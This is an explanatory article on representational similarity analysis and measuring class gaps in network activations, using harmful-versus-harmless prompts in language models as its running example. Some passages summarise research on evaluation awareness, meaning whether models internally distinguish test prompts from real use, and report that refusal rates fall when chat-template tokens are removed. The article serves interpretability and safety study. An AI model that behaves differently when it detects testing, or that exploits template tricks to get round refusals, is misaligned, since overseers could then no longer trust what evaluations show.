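# Representational similarity analysis for comparing class distances in neural network activations

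## What representational similarity analysis measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) describes the internal activity of a neural network or a brain by the distances between its responses to different inputs. The method and its name come from neuroscience, but interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained artificial networks, now often use it to compare classes. A researcher gives the network several inputs from each of two classes, such as animals and vehicles, and checks whether the responses to two animals are closer together than the responses to an animal and a vehicle. If they are, the researcher usually concludes that the network separates the classes. How reliable that conclusion is depends on choices that readers can't see from a published average.

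### Layers, units and activation vectors

An artificial neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers that earlier layers produced. A layer of 4,000 units therefore produces 4,000 numbers for each input. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the input's activation vector in that layer. The inputs, such as images or prompts, are called items.

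An activation vector can be thought of as a point in space. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe each pattern of activity in a brain region as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and say that the arrangement of the points defines the nature of the representation. The same description applies to the units of a neural network. The distance between two points is as easy to compute in 4,000 dimensions as in two, even though nobody can picture the larger space.

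This example uses a five-unit layer and six items, three animals and three vehicles. The activations are invented small whole numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| horse | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| car | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| bus | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| truck | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

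### From vectors to a matrix

The next step is to compute a distance for every pair of items. A popular choice is correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two activation vectors, taken across units. It is 0 when the vectors are perfectly correlated, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

The cat and dog vectors both have a mean of 3, so the deviations from the mean are 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 for the cat and 1, 2, 0, −2, −1 for the dog. Multiplying the deviations unit by unit and adding the products gives 8. The squared deviations of each vector add up to 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8, and the distance is 0.2. Repeating these steps for the other fourteen pairs fills a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).

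| | cat | dog | horse | car | bus | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| horse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| car | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| bus | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| truck | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The diagonal entries are zero because each item is at no distance from itself, and the two halves of the matrix mirror each other across the diagonal. With *n* items there are therefore *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different distances, here 15. The distances within each class are small and form two blocks, animals at the top left and vehicles at the bottom right. The distances between animals and vehicles are large and fill the other two corners. Papers usually print such a matrix as a coloured square in which the blocks are easy to see. The blocks are visible only because the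 items are sorted by class, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out about a matrix of their own. Shuffling the items would hide the blocks without changing any of the distances.

A layer that carried no information about the classes would give a matrix without blocks. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* with an imaginary experiment in which a person sees thirty ripe and thirty unripe apples. In one brain area, the distances look the same whether or not two apples match in ripeness, while in another they are high between ripe and unripe apples and low within each group.

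The class gap summarizes the blocks in a single number, the mean between-class distance minus the mean within-class distance. The mean within-class distance is 0.23 for the animals and 0.13 for the vehicles, or 0.18 with both classes weighted equally. The nine between-class distances average 1.11, so the class gap is 0.93.

### Two procedures under one name

RSA as originally defined uses more than one matrix and does not require classes. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed it as a way to relate brain activity to behaviour and to computational models. Brain activity is hard to compare directly with a model because a brain scan consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue with one measurement each, while a model consists of units, and there is no predefined correspondence between the two. The same problem arises when comparing two people, a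 person and a monkey, or two networks with layers of different sizes.

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. If the model and the brain respond to the same items, their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) have the same rows and columns, regardless of the number of units or voxels. A researcher can then correlate the corresponding entries of the two matrices. A high correlation means that pairs of items far apart in the brain also tend to be far apart in the model. This is a second-order comparison because each matrix entry is already a comparison between two items. *Representational similarity analysis* demonstrated the method by relating the responses of two brain regions, early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, to models ranging widely in complexity.

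Researchers used this kind of analysis on artificial networks before it was called RSA. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) traces RSA to the similarity analyses of mathematical psychology and reports that Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden units of networks in 2000 by correlating the dissimilarity structures of their activity. Later, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118 images to compute one RDM for each layer of a deep network, one for each brain region, and one for each millisecond of a magnetic recording of brain activity. Each RDM has 6,903 distinct distances, so any layer can be compared directly with any region or moment.

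Many interpretability papers use only the beginning of this procedure. They compute one RDM, average its entries by class, and report the class gap as a result of RSA, without comparing the RDM to a second one. Kriegeskorte and Kievit would hardly consider this the complete method, since they call the comparison of RDMs the "key step". *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) also includes the comparison in its four steps, where the second is computing the matrices, the third is comparing them, and the last is statistical inference. The term is used more loosely elsewhere. In the manual of BrainVoyager, a program for analysing brain scans, the "Representational Similarity Analysis" dialog computes RDMs, and a separate dialog for "Second-Level RSA" compares them.

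The main subject here is averaging a single RDM by class. This analysis is legitimate, but the many studies that validated second-order comparisons don't validate it. A second-order comparison measures how similar two representations are, while the class gap measures how one representation separates classes that the researcher chose beforehand.

### Where the class comparison comes from

Researchers compared classes in this way before the name RSA existed. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects neural activity through changes in blood oxygenation, to study how the brain tells kinds of object apart. Six people looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, and at scrambled images. The researchers split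 each person's data into even- and odd-numbered scanner runs and estimated one response pattern per category in each half. They subtracted each voxel's average response across the categories, then correlated the patterns from one half with those from the other.

The within-category correlation for chairs was the correlation between responses to chairs on even runs and responses to chairs on odd runs. A between-category correlation compared responses to chairs on even runs with responses to another category, such as shoes, on odd runs. A comparison counted as a correct identification when the within-category correlation was higher. In one person whose data the paper shows in detail, the within-category correlations were 0.81 for faces and 0.87 for houses, well above the correlations between faces and houses. Across all people and categories, 96% of the pairwise comparisons were correct, compared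 with 50% expected by chance. Under a stricter criterion, which required a category to correlate better with itself than with any of the seven others, the figure was 83%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

Haxby and colleagues wanted to know where this information lay. Some parts of the cortex respond most strongly to faces and others to houses, and these parts alone might have produced the result. So they repeated each comparison without the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 94%. They concluded that the representations of faces and objects are spread widely over this part of the cortex and overlap, and that both weak and strong responses carry information.

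Later brain-imaging work turned the contrast into a difference of averages. The fMRI study *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* measures category information as the within-category correlation minus the between-category correlation. With correlation distance this is the class gap in another notation. Each distance is one minus a correlation, so the ones cancel:

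(1 − *r*<sub>between</sub>) − (1 − *r*<sub>within</sub>) = *r*<sub>within</sub> − *r*<sub>between</sub>

"Within" means something different in network studies than it did for Haxby and colleagues, although the algebra does not show this. They compared a category with itself on two occasions. Each of their patterns summarised the response to many pictures, and the within-category correlation measured how well that summary repeated despite noise. They say that their results do not address patterns that distinguish the members of one category. An artificial network with fixed weights and no random component gives the same activation vector each time it receives the same item, so the distance between two such measurements is always zero. The within-class distance in a network study is therefore measured between different items, such as a cat and a dog in an animal class, and depends on how varied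 the items are that the researcher has grouped under one label. A diverse class has a large within-class distance even without noise, so the "within" and "between" figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

### What the matrix keeps and what it loses

An RDM preserves the items' positions relative to each other, but not which units produce them. In the example above, unit 1 separates the classes cleanly, with activations of 4 or 5 for every animal and 1 or 2 for every vehicle. Unit 5 has the values 1, 2 and 2 in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Swapping these two units' columns for all six items moves the distinction from unit 1 to unit 5 but leaves all fifteen distances unchanged. This is an advantage for second-order comparison because it removes the need to match individual units, but it also means that the RDM can't be used to identify the units responsible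 for a distinction.

Averaging by class removes more information. Kriegeskorte and Kievit drew ten hypothetical arrangements of items, most of them with two classes. In one, both classes form clusters of distinct items. In another, one class has collapsed to a single point while the other stays spread out. The two matrices look different, but with suitably chosen distances, both would have the same class gap. They also drew classes that can be separated by a boundary even though all the items form a single cluster, so a matrix without conspicuous blocks does not prove that class information is missing.

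Pohl and colleagues distinguish several properties that people conflate when they say that a neural response represents something. Large distances between classes indicate that the response is sensitive to the class, and small distances within a class suggest that it is invariant to differences among the members. But a dissimilarity matrix does not show whether the response is functional, meaning that later processing uses it. That is a causal question, and to answer it in an artificial network, a researcher would have to alter the activations and see whether the output changed.

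Pattern comparisons of this kind may also not be enough to decide between accounts of how a representation works. Cowell and Cottrell trained a network on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study and analysed the activation patterns in one of its layers. The results were consistent with two brain-imaging studies that reached contradictory conclusions, one of them by Haxby and colleagues. A single known mechanism had therefore produced the kind of evidence used to support both conclusions.

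### Questions to ask of a reported class gap

To interpret a reported class gap of 0.93 in some layer, a reader first needs to know which items produced it. If every animal stood on grass and every vehicle on a road, the network might be responding to the background. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, ripe apples are red and unripe ones green, so a response to colour could be mistaken for a response to ripeness. Haxby and colleagues checked for a similar problem by reanalysing older data, in which they matched responses to photographs with responses to line drawings of the same categories. Identification was still 96% correct, so simple properties of the photographs were an unlikely explanation.

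Interpreting a gap of 0.93 also requires knowing which distance measure was used. The gap is large for correlation distance, which has a maximum of 2, but could be trivial for Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which has no upper limit.

The spread of the distances matters as well as their averages. In the invented matrix, the within-class distances run from 0.1 to 0.3 and the between-class distances from 0.9 to 1.3, so the two sets do not overlap. In other data with the same two averages, they could overlap heavily, and many vehicles might then be closer to some animal than to another vehicle. One common statistical test reassigns the class labels at random and counts how often the gap between the averages is at least as large as the observed one. With only six items, there are twenty ways to label three as animals and three as vehicles, and two of these, the true labelling and the same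 labelling with the classes swapped, give the observed gap. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, so even the perfect blocks in this example would miss the customary threshold of 0.05.

A gap of 0.93 directly supports the claim that, in this layer and by this distance, these items lie closer on average to members of their own class than to members of the other. It does not establish that a flat boundary divides the classes, which a researcher can check by training a linear classifier on some items and scoring it on others. The still stronger claim that the network relies on the distinction to produce its output requires an experiment on the network itself.

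## Choosing the items and extracting the activations

Before computing any distance, a researcher must choose which items represent each class and which activation vectors to keep for each item. Much of the recent evidence on these choices comes from language models, where the items are prompts. Researchers often compare harmful requests, which a chat model is supposed to refuse, with harmless ones.

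### Sampling the classes

The items are a sample from a class that is usually far larger, and the size of that sample is the number of items, not the number of pairs. Ten prompts form 45 within-class pairs, but each prompt belongs to nine of them, so one odd prompt affects 20% of the distances. With 100 prompts, it affects 2%.

Rewordings create a related problem. Suppose each class contains five requests in four wordings each, or 20 prompts. Suppose also that in some layer, two wordings of the same request are 0.1 apart and any two different requests are 0.5 apart, whether or not they belong to the same class. The layer carries no information about the classes, but 30 of the 190 within-class pairs are rewordings, which lowers the mean within-class distance to 0.44 while the between-class mean stays at 0.5. The class gap of 0.06 comes entirely from the rewordings. If each class consisted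 of 20 wordings of a single request, the gap would be 0.4.

Using one wording per request avoids this, as does excluding pairs of rewordings of the same request from the within-class average. Readers of a published study should check how many distinct requests its items include, especially if a language model generated the items from a few examples.

### Matching the classes

A confound is a property, such as length, topic or format, that differs between the classes and could produce the distances by itself. Suppose the harmful items are short questions, such as "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?", and the harmless items are long instructions, such as "Write a three-paragraph history of the bicycle for a school newsletter and end with two questions for discussion." A layer that responds only to harmfulness might place two prompts 0.2 apart if both are harmful or both harmless, and 0.8 apart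 otherwise. A layer that responds only to form could give the same distances, with 0.2 between two short questions or two long instructions and 0.8 between one of each.

| Items | Layer responds to | Mean within-class distance | Mean between-class distance | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful short, harmless long | harmfulness | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Harmful short, harmless long | form | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
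| Both classes in both forms, same-form pairs only | harmfulness | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both classes in both forms, same-form pairs only | form | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the original items, the two layers have identical RDMs. Neither more prompts of the same kind nor a statistical test would distinguish them, because the gap between the between-class and within-class means is real in both. The researcher needs long harmful instructions and short harmless questions, and has to compare prompts of the same form. Averaging over all pairs gives nearly the same answer, with a slight bias. With five prompts of each form in each class, the layer that responds to form has a within-class mean of 0.53 and a between-class mean of 0.50. The gap is negative because no item is paired with itself, so same-form pairs make up a smaller share of the pairs within a class than between classes.

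Public prompt collections often differ in these ways. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, to distinguish harmful collections from harmless ones. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%. Classifiers trained on the last-layer activations of language models did little better, at over 98%. The collections differ so much on the surface that a network could separate them without representing harm.

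To see what the activation classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its structure and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and harmless instructions from Alpaca, was 99.5% accurate on the original requests but only 20.6% accurate on the cleaned ones, most of which it labelled harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to 96.0%. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, the cleaned prompts lay among the harmful originals. Wang and colleagues were testing classifiers, but a class gap measured on the same collections would be exposed to the same confound.

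Matching the classes on one property is not enough, because they may still differ in others. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents the difference between test questions and ordinary use. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat prompts. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of benchmark questions and chat prompts from each, which left 1,076 prompts per class with similar lengths. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations, then separated the classes almost perfectly. But when a language model rewrote the chat prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. A formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so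 the probe depended on layout.

Putting both formats in both classes reduced the error on the rewritten chat prompts to 7.2%. This suggests that the activations also carry information about context, but the probe may have learned to recognise MuTual, the dialogue collection that supplied all the conversational evaluation prompts. The rewriting also introduced a confound, because some rewritten prompts contained filled-in answers. Until Devbunova removed them, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Researchers who generate matched items with a language model therefore need to read them.

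Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test the models' own classifications instead of their activations. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random evaluation prompt receives a higher score than a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on an earlier set of chat transcripts but 0.508 on the prompts that crossed format with context. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. In other rewriting tests, probes on activations stayed above 0.98 where the models' answers fell below chance. A matched design can therefore remove one kind of evidence for a distinction but not another.

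The strictest remedy is a matched-pair design, in which every harmful item has a harmless partner with the same structure, length and topic, differing in as few words as possible. Including the distances between partners biases the between-class mean downward, because partners resemble each other for reasons unrelated to class. For example, in a layer without class information, ten pairs might have partners 0.1 apart and all other prompts 0.5 apart. The ten partner distances would lower the between-class mean to 0.46 and produce a class gap of −0.04. Leaving them out restores a gap of zero. It also makes the comparison exact, because every remaining between-class pair combines two sentence frames that also occur together within each class.

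Even matched pairs differ in vocabulary, because at least one word has to change to make a harmless prompt harmful. Wang and colleagues found that their classifiers labelled 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful. These prompts include questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Adding such prompts to the harmless class makes it less likely that alarming words alone account for the distance between the classes.

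### Choosing a layer and a token

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. To get a single vector for a prompt, researchers either use one token's vector or average the vectors of several tokens. In the usual chat models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and those before it. Many studies use the last token because only its activation can reflect the whole prompt.

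The activation at the last token also reflects the token itself, so punctuation can create a class gap if the harmful prompts end in question marks and the harmless ones in full stops. Averaging over tokens reduces this effect but makes distances depend on prompt length. The more tokens an average includes, the more their individual differences cancel out, so long prompts tend to lie closer together than short ones.

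The researcher must also decide whether to include the chat template, the fixed text and markers placed around a user's message in a chat model's input. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) places the input text inside the template but averages the activations over only the tokens of that text. It then subtracts a baseline, the mean activation for 100 other words. Subtracting a baseline leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes correlation distances, so a paper should report it.

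These choices matter to different degrees. *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (2022) compared three ways of combining tokens, taking each unit's mean, maximum or minimum, in every layer of four language models. It measured how well the resulting similarities between words agreed with human judgements. The method of combining tokens made only a modest difference. The best layer was the eighth of 24 in RoBERTa, the second of three in a word-based network and the first of three in the other two models, so a layer's success in one model is a poor predictor of which layer will work well in another.

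### Harmfulness and refusal at two tokens

The choice of token can determine which classes appear in the activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole input. Only the chat template's closing tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn, lie between them. They first observed that Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B refuse less often without these closing tokens. On harmful instructions from AdvBench, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

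Models usually refuse harmful prompts and accept harmless ones, so a gap between the activations for the two could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. To separate these, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. In each layer, they computed the average activation vector, or centroid, for refused harmful instructions and for accepted harmless ones. They then used cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, to find which centroid the exceptions were closer to on average.

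| Exceptions | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful | closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless | closer to refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that the activations grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal a few template tokens later. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama2. They also tested the neighbouring tokens, averaging over layers 9 to 20, and found the grouping by harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token. A study that compared only refused harmful prompts with accepted harmless ones could find a class gap at either token, but could not tell whether harmfulness or refusal caused it.

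The classes were not matched, however. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca and XSTest. This does little to weaken the refusal result, because refused XSTest prompts lay closer to harmful requests from other collections than to harmless prompts, including some from XSTest itself. At the last instruction token, though, grouping prompts by harmfulness also groups them by collection, so the form of the prompts might contribute to the result. Alarming words are an unlikely explanation, since the refused XSTest prompts contained words such as "strangle" and still lay closer to the harmless centroid at that token.

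An intervention gives better evidence that the difference concerns harm. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. They then shifted the activations in the direction from the harmless centroid to the harmful one, measured at the last instruction token. This changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting the activations in the refusal direction generally did not. A difference in prompt format alone would not obviously have that effect.

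In a further test, Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the centroids of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and applied it to a content-moderation collection published by OpenAI. The Qwen2 version detected only 20–51% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a few harmful examples from OpenAI's collection, such as 50 from one category, raised this to 83–95%. The Llama2 version detected 80–94% without these additions. The original harmful requests were therefore too narrow a sample to represent harmful text in general, at least for Qwen2.

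### Baselines for the inputs

A researcher can estimate how much of a class gap comes from the inputs by repeating the analysis on an untrained network. Its weights are random, but it still tends to give similar activations for similar inputs. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) demonstrated this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, using pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. From a late layer of the untrained network, a linear classifier could identify the large letter or the small one, each with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. In another set of pictures, it identified the colour of objects perfectly.

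Hermann and Lampinen also correlated the RDMs of different networks. Networks trained to recognise one property, such as shape, were more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on another property. Much of the structure in an RDM can therefore exist before training. A class gap is evidence that the network learned the distinction if the gap is clearly smaller in an untrained copy, but not if it is just as large there. The comparison needs several untrained copies, because each set of random weights gives a somewhat different gap.

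Language models show the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) averaged a randomly initialised BERT's activations over the tokens of each of 300 film reviews, and found that a probe could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. The untrained baseline can also strengthen a result. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019), sentences of the same grammatical class might have resembled each other only because they shared function words, such as "and". But these sentences were more similar for trained models than for models that had seen only 20 sentences, so shared function words could not account for all of the similarity.

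*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends other randomised comparisons, including partly trained networks and networks with only some blocks reset. It also suggests applying a random orthogonal transformation to the activations, but this cannot serve as a baseline for Euclidean class distances because it leaves every distance unchanged.

An input-level baseline computes the class gap without using the network's layers. It represents each prompt by its word counts or by the average of its input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before its first layer. A clear gap in word counts means that the classes differ in vocabulary, so any claim that a later layer represents something more abstract needs better-matched items. The gap does not disprove the claim, because people express harmful intentions through their choice of words. The raw gaps are also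 hard to compare, since distances between word counts and between activations can have very different ranges.

Embeddings are a stronger baseline than word counts because training has shaped them. If the embeddings already show the gap, the later layers may only be passing it on. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) applied RSA to embeddings alone and tracked their semantic and syntactic organisation. A study can also use both kinds of baseline. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) compared trained models with untrained versions and with a fixed vector of 768 numbers for each word. Such checks matter for harmfulness because Wang and colleagues' classifiers reached 94–98% accuracy in the first layer after the embeddings, where little processing has taken place.

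The remaining baseline compares two groups whose difference should not matter to the claim, such as Alpaca prompts and prompts from another harmless collection. If these are as far apart as harmful and harmless prompts, a difference in source is enough to produce the reported gap. A much smaller gap makes that explanation less likely, provided that the two collections differ in form about as much as the original classes do. Splitting the harmless prompts at random is of little use here because the expected gap is zero whatever the confounds.

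### Selecting the best layer

Many studies compute the class gap in every layer and report the largest. This inflates the result even if each calculation is correct. Suppose that a model has 32 layers, none of which carries information about the classes, and that a test gives a false positive in 5% of cases. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. The reported gap also tends to be too large. With independent, normally distributed errors, the largest of 32 gaps would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. Trying three ways of choosing or combining tokens in each layer raises the number of candidates to 96.

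Correcting the test for the number of layers controls false positives, but the measured gap is still inflated. To avoid both problems, a researcher can choose the layer and token with one set of items and measure the gap with another, or fix both choices in advance. Reporting every layer lets readers judge how much the choice of layer matters. Devbunova, for example, reports that the probe misclassified between 94.3% and 94.6% of rewritten chat prompts in each of five layers between the 8th and the 31st. A gap that appears in one layer but not in its neighbours is much less trustworthy.

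## Correlation distance and the alternatives to it

Correlation distance is the classical choice for comparing activation vectors, but van den Bosch and colleagues see strong statistical arguments for other measures. They describe squared Euclidean, Mahalanobis and cross-validated distances as now standard in neuroscience. Each measure discards different information, so two classes may appear to differ under one measure but not another.

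### The formula and its link to Euclidean distance

For two activation vectors *x* and *y*, with means *x̄* and *ȳ* across units, correlation distance is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*)²]

where each sum runs over the units. Take a layer of three units with *x* = (4, 2, 3) and *y* = (15, 10, 5). The deviations from the means are (1, −1, 0) and (5, 0, −5), so the correlation is 5/√(2 × 50), or 0.5, and the distance is also 0.5.

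A geometric calculation gives the same number. Centring each vector across its units leaves the deviations above, and scaling them to length one gives (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, −1)/√2. Their difference is (0, −1, 1)/√2, which has squared length 1, and half of that is 0.5. In general, if *u* and *v* are centred and have length one, the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 − 2*u*·*v*, and *u*·*v* is their correlation *r*. The squared distance is therefore 2(1 − *r*), twice the correlation distance. Van den Bosch and colleagues state the relation for vectors scaled to unit variance instead of unit length, where the squared distance must be divided by the number of units to give 2(1 − *r*).

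Correlation distance is a squared distance, and it grows faster than the angle between the centred vectors. Doubling the angle from 60 to 120 degrees triples the distance, from 0.5 to 1.5. An average of correlation distances therefore gives extra weight to pairs that lie far apart.

### What each distance leaves out

Cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, uses the same formula as correlation distance but without subtracting the means. Euclidean distance neither subtracts the means nor rescales the vectors. The table gives the distance from (4, 2, 3) to three other vectors.

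| Distance | (14, 12, 13), 10 added to every unit | (20, 10, 15), every unit multiplied by 5 | (15, 10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Euclidean | 17.3 | 21.5 | 13.7 |

Correlation distance doesn't change when a vector's mean or length changes. Cosine distance changes with the mean but not the length, and Euclidean distance changes with both. The measures also rank the vectors differently, since (15, 10, 5) is the farthest of the three by correlation distance and the nearest by Euclidean distance.

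Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the units vary together. In the form that van den Bosch and colleagues use, it is (*x* − *y*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *y*), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Suppose the noise in two units has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If one item exceeds another by 1 in both units, the squared Euclidean distance is 2, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 1.1 because noise often produces such a difference. If the item is 1 higher in one unit and 1 lower in the other, the squared Euclidean distance is also 2, but the Mahalanobis distance is 10.

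A network with fixed weights has no measurement noise, so a researcher who wants a Mahalanobis distance usually has to replace Σ with something else, such as the covariance among items of the same class. The distance then measures separation relative to the spread of the classes. With 100 items in each of two classes, the covariance matrix of 4,096 units has no inverse, which the distance requires, because 200 items can't vary in 4,096 independent directions. For brain recordings with far fewer channels, Van den Bosch and colleagues advise pulling such estimates towards a simpler matrix or using only each unit's variance. A matrix fitted to the compared items can also make their classes look tighter than they are, so the researcher should estimate the covariance from separate items.

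### Noise and cross-validated distances

Noise tends to increase the measured distance between two patterns, because in a space with many dimensions almost any random disturbance points away from the line between them. If two items have identical true patterns in 100 units, and each measurement adds independent noise with variance 0.1 to every unit, the expected squared Euclidean distance is 20 instead of 0.

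A cross-validated distance removes this bias by using two independent measurements of each item. The researcher subtracts one item from the other within each measurement, multiplies the two differences unit by unit and adds the products. Suppose two items have identical true patterns, but noise makes their difference (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) in one measurement and (−0.1, −0.2, 0.2) in the other. The squared Euclidean distances are 0.14 and 0.09, while the cross-validated estimate is −0.03 + 0.04 + 0.02, or 0.03. A true difference would appear in both measurements and add to the sum, whereas the contribution of independent noise averages to zero. With more than two measurements, the researcher averages the estimate over all pairs of different measurements. Weighting the products by the inverse noise covariance gives the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis.

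These estimates are sometimes negative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes them as distributed symmetrically about zero when the true distance is zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn against deleting the negative values or replacing them with zeros, because either would bring the bias back. A drawback of cross-validated estimates is that they vary more than ordinary ones (Diedrichsen, 2020).

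The evidence for preferring them comes from brain imaging. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared correlation distance, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance, and classifier accuracy in simulations and four fMRI datasets. It recommends the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance over both correlation distance and classifier accuracy, partly because its zero point is meaningful. It also found that correcting for correlated noise made every measure more reliable. Ritchie (2022) reopened the question of whether this correction helps, using three fMRI datasets, so its benefit isn't settled even in brain imaging.

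Cross-validation has no effect for a single deterministic forward pass, because the two differences are identical and their inner product is the squared Euclidean distance. It becomes useful when the activations vary randomly between runs. For example, a researcher might generate a model's answers by random sampling and average the activations over each answer. Ten answers per prompt could then be split into two sets of five to give the two independent measurements. Chance also affects the distance between two centroids, because each centroid depends on which items were sampled.

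Noise affects the class gap less than it affects the individual distances. With squared Euclidean distance and equally weighted classes, noise that is independent across items raises the mean within-class and between-class distances by the same amount, even if one class is noisier. The gap is then correct on average, although comparing the two classes' spreads would still give a wrong result. With correlation distance, however, noise shrinks the gap because it pulls every correlation towards zero.

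### When a few units dominate

Correlation distance can depend almost entirely on a few units. Suppose that one unit in a layer of 4,096 has the value 100 for every item, while the other 4,095 vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the large unit, the correlation distance between any two items would be about 1. The large unit adds about 10,000 to the sum of products and to each sum of squares, while the others add about 4,095 to each sum of squares but almost nothing to the sum of products. The correlation is therefore roughly 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, and the distance is 0.29.

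A unit with the same large activation for every item compresses all the distances by the same factor. A class gap of 0.2 in the other units would shrink to 0.06, but the ranking of the pairs would stay nearly the same. A large unit that varies between items distorts the comparison more. Suppose its activation is 100 for prompts ending in a full stop and 0 for prompts ending in a question mark, and all the harmless prompts are statements and all the harmful ones are questions. The harmless prompts are then 0.29 apart and all other pairs about 1 apart, which gives a class gap of 0.35 even though 4,095 of the 4,096 units contain no class information. Euclidean distance removes the effect of a constant unit, because the constant cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, but it doesn't remove the effect of a varying one. The punctuation unit would add 10,000 to the squared distance between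 a statement and a question, while all the other units together would add about 8,190.

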